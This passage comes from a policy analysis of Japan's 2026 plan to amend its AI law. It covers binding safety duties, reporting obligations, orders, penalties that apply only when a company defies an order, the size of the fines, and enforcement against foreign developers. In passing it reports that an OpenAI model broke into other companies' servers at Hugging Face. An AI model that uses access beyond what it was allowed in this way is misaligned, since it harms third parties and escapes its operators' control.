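- **Copyright.** Rights holders can ask a court to stop an infringement and award damages, whatever the government does.
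- **Platforms.** Since April 2025, large social networks, including X, have had to respond promptly to requests to remove harmful posts. The communications ministry can order a network to comply.

A developer that receives soft advice about one of these subjects therefore also has to consider a possible order or lawsuit. But no comparable law covers a model that could help someone attack a hospital. According to 日本時事新聞, the secretariat of the working group that reviewed the Act in autumn 2026 similarly wrote that existing laws did not adequately cover companies that provide AI as a service.

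The government can also threaten to pass a new law. The Act has had a review clause from the start, under which the government will examine how the Act is working and take "necessary measures", so companies can understand the threat without politicians mentioning it in every letter.

The threat of a new law is weaker than it looks, because the law would apply to every developer. Suppose the law would cost each developer 1% of annual revenue, and one company's refusal raises the chance of it passing by five percentage points. The refusal then has an expected cost to that company of 0.05% of annual revenue, which is half the cost of the filter in the worked example and a fortieth of the cost of the delay. Rivals that cooperated would bear the same expected cost. The threat is weaker still against a developer that wants regulation, as Anthropic says it does.

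Another objection to penalties is that they can make companies guarded. Engineers who might have explained a fault to officials over the phone will let lawyers answer if doing so themselves could lead to a fine. The advisers who designed the Act had a related worry that regulation would discourage research.

### The review of October and November 2026

The working group took 30 days to get from its first meeting to the outline of a bill.

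On 28 October, Akihisa Shiozaki opened the first meeting as state minister at the Cabinet Office. A year earlier, as a lawmaker, he had suggested using Article 16 against OpenAI over Sora. He told the group that it was no longer enough to debate whether to tighten or loosen regulation. One member warned against treating every risk as a matter for AI law, and another warned that companies would hold back if they could not tell whether the rules applied to them. But members also raised the possibility of issuing emergency orders, and of punishing dangerous conduct directly, where public safety was at stake.

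On 11 November, two days after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told an international conference that Japan would review its AI law, the secretariat presented a draft. It described a strong need for binding rules only where an AI system above a certain level of ability posed one of a set of specified risks. Existing laws and guidelines would cover everything else. The draft proposed a safety duty, reports to the government, recommendations, and orders with penalties for disobedience. According to a summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, Kyodo reported that the government wanted to be able to act against malicious companies that refused to discuss a problem.

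On 18 November, the Cabinet Office circulated a fuller outline to members instead of holding a meeting. The outline, which 日本時事新聞 describes in detail, rejected regulation of AI development and use as such and said that the national policy of promoting AI did not need to change. It also widened AISI's role and split the reporting duty in two, so that companies would report serious harm on their own initiative and answer the government's questions.

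On 27 November, the group outlined the bill. Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) that the government wants to finish drafting it soon and submit it to the Diet. Until the Diet passes the bill and it takes effect, officials have only the current Act.

### What the bill would add

The table compares the current Act with the proposal as the outlines describe it.

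| | Current Act | Proposed bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | Businesses must cooperate with government measures | Providers of highly capable AI must take measures against specified risks |
| Information | Companies may decline to answer | Companies must report serious harm and answer official demands |
| Requests for change | Guidance and advice | Recommendations |
| Orders | None | Binding orders on safety measures |
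| Penalties | None | For breaking a reporting duty or an order |
| AISI | Tests models, with the developer's consent where it needs special access | A wider role, with the details still open |

The safety duty covers misuse for cyberattacks or terrorism and unexpected behaviour that could seriously disrupt society. Companies would have to make their models refuse questions about attack methods or how to make biological weapons, according to a Kyodo report summarised in IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026). They would also have to stop their models from breaking into other companies' servers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.

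The law would cover a service if its model was capable enough to play a central part in serious harm and enough people in Japan used it. The working group has not set a number for either test. It wants to consider exempting specialised services that pose little risk. The law would "naturally" cover foreign services that meet both tests. The drafters apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026), a longer version of the Jiji report.

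Because of the focus on services, the law might not cover a new model that a developer uses only inside its own laboratory and offers to nobody in Japan, even though several of the worrying incidents of 2026 happened during internal use or testing. The November draft left open how to treat research, development and the provision of services, so the bill could still cover such models.

An order about "safety measures" could require a company to add a filter to a chatbot already on sale, or to finish certain tests before a launch. Adding the filter would be much less useful against a dangerous new model. The outlines do not settle whether officials could delay a release by ordering the tests.

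### Penalties for defiance only

The working group chose what it calls indirect penalties, which punish a company for defying an order or a demand for a report rather than for the underlying conduct.

Suppose a chatbot gives a user a working plan for attacking a hospital's computers. The developer has probably failed in its safety duty, but there is no penalty for that failure. Officials ask for a report, and the company can be punished if it refuses. If they find the safeguards inadequate, they recommend changes. If the company ignores the recommendation, they order the changes, and it can be punished for disobeying the order. One passage of the 18 November outline seemed to penalize ignoring a recommendation, but in the later Kyodo report the penalty comes after the order.

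This design partly addresses the worry about guarded companies. Suppose, with invented figures, that disclosing an incident costs a developer $10 million in bad publicity, while hiding it costs $100 million if the truth comes out. Disclosure is then cheaper on average if the chance of discovery is above 10%. A $50 million fine for the incident would raise those costs to $60 million and $150 million, so the chance of discovery would have to be above 40% before disclosure was cheaper. The company would therefore have more reason to hide the incident. Fining it only for hiding the incident would instead lower the threshold below 10%.

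The disadvantage is that a company can ignore its safety duty until it receives an order, then comply at the last moment and pay nothing. That may be tolerable for a filter, but it is a serious weakness when one release could cause irreversible harm. This is presumably why a member raised direct penalties and emergency orders in October. The outline rejected direct penalties, and its five items do not include emergency orders.

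The procedure could also be too slow. Japanese authorities normally have to let a company respond before they issue an order against it. OpenAI replaced GPT-6.1 Astra, the model it held back in September, with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If a recommendation and an order each took two months, officials could order changes to a model that the company no longer sold.

### How large the penalties might be

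*Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reports that companies could face fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) and individuals up to a year in prison. These figures are unconfirmed, since neither the outline of 18 November nor the Jiji and Kyodo reports on the outline of the bill gave amounts. But they are plausible because they match the maximum penalties for disobeying orders under Japan's privacy law and its law on harmful social media posts.

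If the figure is right, the fine would be tiny for a frontier developer. The comparison below uses Anthropic's annualized sales in the third quarter of 2026, about $68 billion.

| Law | Maximum fine | Amount for Anthropic | Time to earn it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japan's bill, as reported by Faisal | 100 million yen | $628,000 | 5 minutes |
| California's law | $1 million | $1 million | 8 minutes |
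| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | About $2 billion | 11 days |

The maximum fine in Europe is more than 3,000 times the reported maximum in Japan. The filter in the worked example cost $68 million, so paying the Japanese fine would be far cheaper than adding the filter. Even if the Japanese government could impose its maximum fine every week for a year, the total would be about $33 million.

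The European fine is big enough to affect a company's decision about a delay, but only if the company thinks the fine is likely. In the worked example, the fine would raise the loss from refusing and being named from 0.68 to 3.68. A delay that cost 2 would then make financial sense if the company put the chance of being named and fined above 54%.

A fixed fine is heavier for small companies. For a Japanese start-up with annual revenue of 1 billion yen, a fine of 100 million yen is a tenth of that revenue. If the government wants the penalty to matter to the larger companies it mainly has in mind, it will have to link the maximum fine to revenue.

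A prison sentence would worry managers more than the fine would. But the executives who decide when to release a model mostly live in the United States, whose extradition treaty with Japan covers offences punishable by more than a year in prison, so a maximum of exactly one year would not qualify. The threat would mainly affect people who live in Japan or want to travel there, and local sales staff have little control over what headquarters does.

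### Enforcing an order abroad

Japan can apply its law to a foreign company that serves Japanese customers, but it cannot send officials to search an office in San Francisco without American consent. American courts generally do not enforce other countries' fines. Faisal reports that the bill would allow on-site inspections. Inspectors could visit a developer's Tokyo office, but they would be unlikely to find the training data or test results they needed there.

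Collecting the money would probably be easy, since the large developers have offices and customers in Japan and the sum is trivial to them. Getting the company to change its model would be harder. None of the five items in the November outline is a power to suspend or block a service, which would be equivalent to revoking a licence, the sanction at the top of the pyramid. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, but Japan has been reluctant to block websites, partly because its constitution protects the secrecy of communications. Blocking a popular chatbot would also conflict with the government's aim of widening AI use.

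Japanese lawmakers have faced this problem before. When they strengthened telecommunications law against foreign operators in 2020, they required those operators to appoint a representative in Japan and let the ministry publish the names of companies that broke the law. Faisal reports that the AI bill would similarly let the government name companies that ignored recommendations or orders. If this is confirmed, officials would have a clear legal basis for naming a company that refuses, which Article 16 does not give them.

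The amended law would still depend heavily on reputation. In the worked example, being named costs a company of Anthropic's size about $460 million, more than 700 times the reported fine. The bill might affect developers' finances mainly by making naming more likely and more damaging.

At present, a developer that refuses can truthfully tell the public that it considered voluntary advice and disagreed. If it ignored an order, the public would learn that it was breaking Japanese law. Banks and ministries would then find it hard to keep buying from it, and a listed company might have to explain the dispute to its investors. Foreign regulators could also give more weight to a formal decision, reached after the company had a chance to reply, than to a minister's remarks at a press conference.

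Japanese businesses that build other companies' models into their own products could have a further reason to stop using the refusing developer's models. The working group is wary of imposing a developer's duties on businesses that merely add a model whose safety the law already ensures. If the bill keeps that reasoning, a business using a model from a developer that is openly breaching an order could no longer be sure it would be spared those duties.

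Some evidence suggests that foreign technology companies obey Japanese law even when the penalty is negligible. In 2022 the government pressed 48 of them to register in Japan, as company law already required. Google and Meta were among those that registered, although the fine for not registering was at most 1 million yen. Registering costs far less than delaying a model, however, so the case is evidence only about routine matters, such as incident reports. On those, a company that would ignore a request will probably obey a clear legal duty.

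### What companies told the working group

Developers gave the working group their views on 11 November, before it wrote the outline. SB Intuitions, the SoftBank subsidiary that develops Japanese models, was the most concerned about enforcement abroad. It warned that if the rules did not reach services provided by foreign companies or from foreign servers, the burden would fall on the businesses that took precautions in Japan. It asked for a system that treated providers the same wherever they were located. SB Intuitions competes with American developers, so it has an interest in this argument. An unnamed member of the working group had made the same point in October. SB Intuitions also wanted officials to limit reports to what they needed and avoid excessive demands for trade secrets.

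Anthropic Japan supported binding, government-supervised rules for only the developers of the most advanced models. It proposed compulsory reports of serious incidents and a risk report every six months. It also wanted a single evaluation and a single report to be valid in several countries, and reports under the Hiroshima AI Process to count towards the legal duty.

This form of regulation would require fairly little extra work from Anthropic, because the company already publishes risk reports. Japan would benefit too, since a report that also had to satisfy EU regulators would probably be more thorough than one written for the Japanese government alone. But a shared report could miss risks specific to Japan, such as a weakness in software that Japanese hospitals use, so Japanese officials would still need the right to ask about them.

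Google was more wary. It advised against a rigid approach to frontier AI and asked the government not to impose duties before a company offers a model to the public. It wanted incident reports to fit the existing system for cyberattacks, and safety standards to apply to every provider, regardless of size, nationality or whether the provider lets people download its models.

Google's request about timing matters most to whether Japan could slow a dangerous release. Without any duty before launch, officials could issue an order only once the model was in use. That would be too late for a model whose weights anyone can download, because copies would remain in circulation. A later order could still reduce the harm from a chatbot that runs on the company's own servers.

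The outline of 18 November promised much of what the companies wanted: rules aligned with foreign law, protection for trade secrets, no duplicate paperwork and coverage of foreign services. These aims are sensible, and the overlap does not show that the companies wrote the policy. The group also proposed the orders and penalties that Google's submission had implicitly opposed. The companies may have more influence over the details still undecided, including the ability threshold and the size of the fine.

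### Whether soft enforcement failed or prepared the way

The review can be read as an admission that relying on voluntary cooperation had failed. Some businesses had not cooperated, and within 14 months of the Act taking full effect, officials were drafting penalties. The group wrote that the government's ability to gather information quickly in an emergency was "indispensable", which implies that Article 16 could not guarantee it.

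It can also look like the plan working as intended. The advisers had recommended binding rules where voluntary action could not be expected to work, and the Act included a review clause. In February 2024, before the Act existed, *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (Tonomura, Okada, Ikegai and colleagues, 2024) compared the binding rules emerging in Europe, the United States and China and asked whether frontier models needed legislation in Japan. Tonomura, Okada and Ikegai are among the seven members of the 2026 working group now drafting the rules. On this view, the soft law gave companies a fair chance, and their refusals gave the government a reason for a harder law that it would have struggled to justify in 2025.

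The evidence of failure is stronger for requests for information. Companies that saw the review clause as a serious threat would be expected to cooperate with the first investigations to avoid a tougher law, but some did not. There is also no public evidence that officials ever told a developer that its refusal would lead to legislation. An unspoken threat can work, but this one did not get those companies to answer the investigators' questions.

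Japan is not known to have asked a developer to delay a model, so it is harder to conclude that advice failed to change how developers build or release them.

The dangers also changed, and the working group cited growing concern since the start of 2026 about AI-assisted cyberattacks, weapons and unexpected behaviour. The government might well have proposed orders and penalties even if every company had answered every letter. It still uses softer methods elsewhere, such as the code on training data it drafted in August, which is not legally binding.

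The months before the Diet votes are a chance to test whether the threat of legislation works. Companies now know roughly what the law would require and can still influence its details. If the businesses that ignored Article 16 investigations start to answer, the prospect of binding rules will probably have influenced them more than the advice did. The government could show whether this is happening by repeating its old questions now and publishing how many companies reply.
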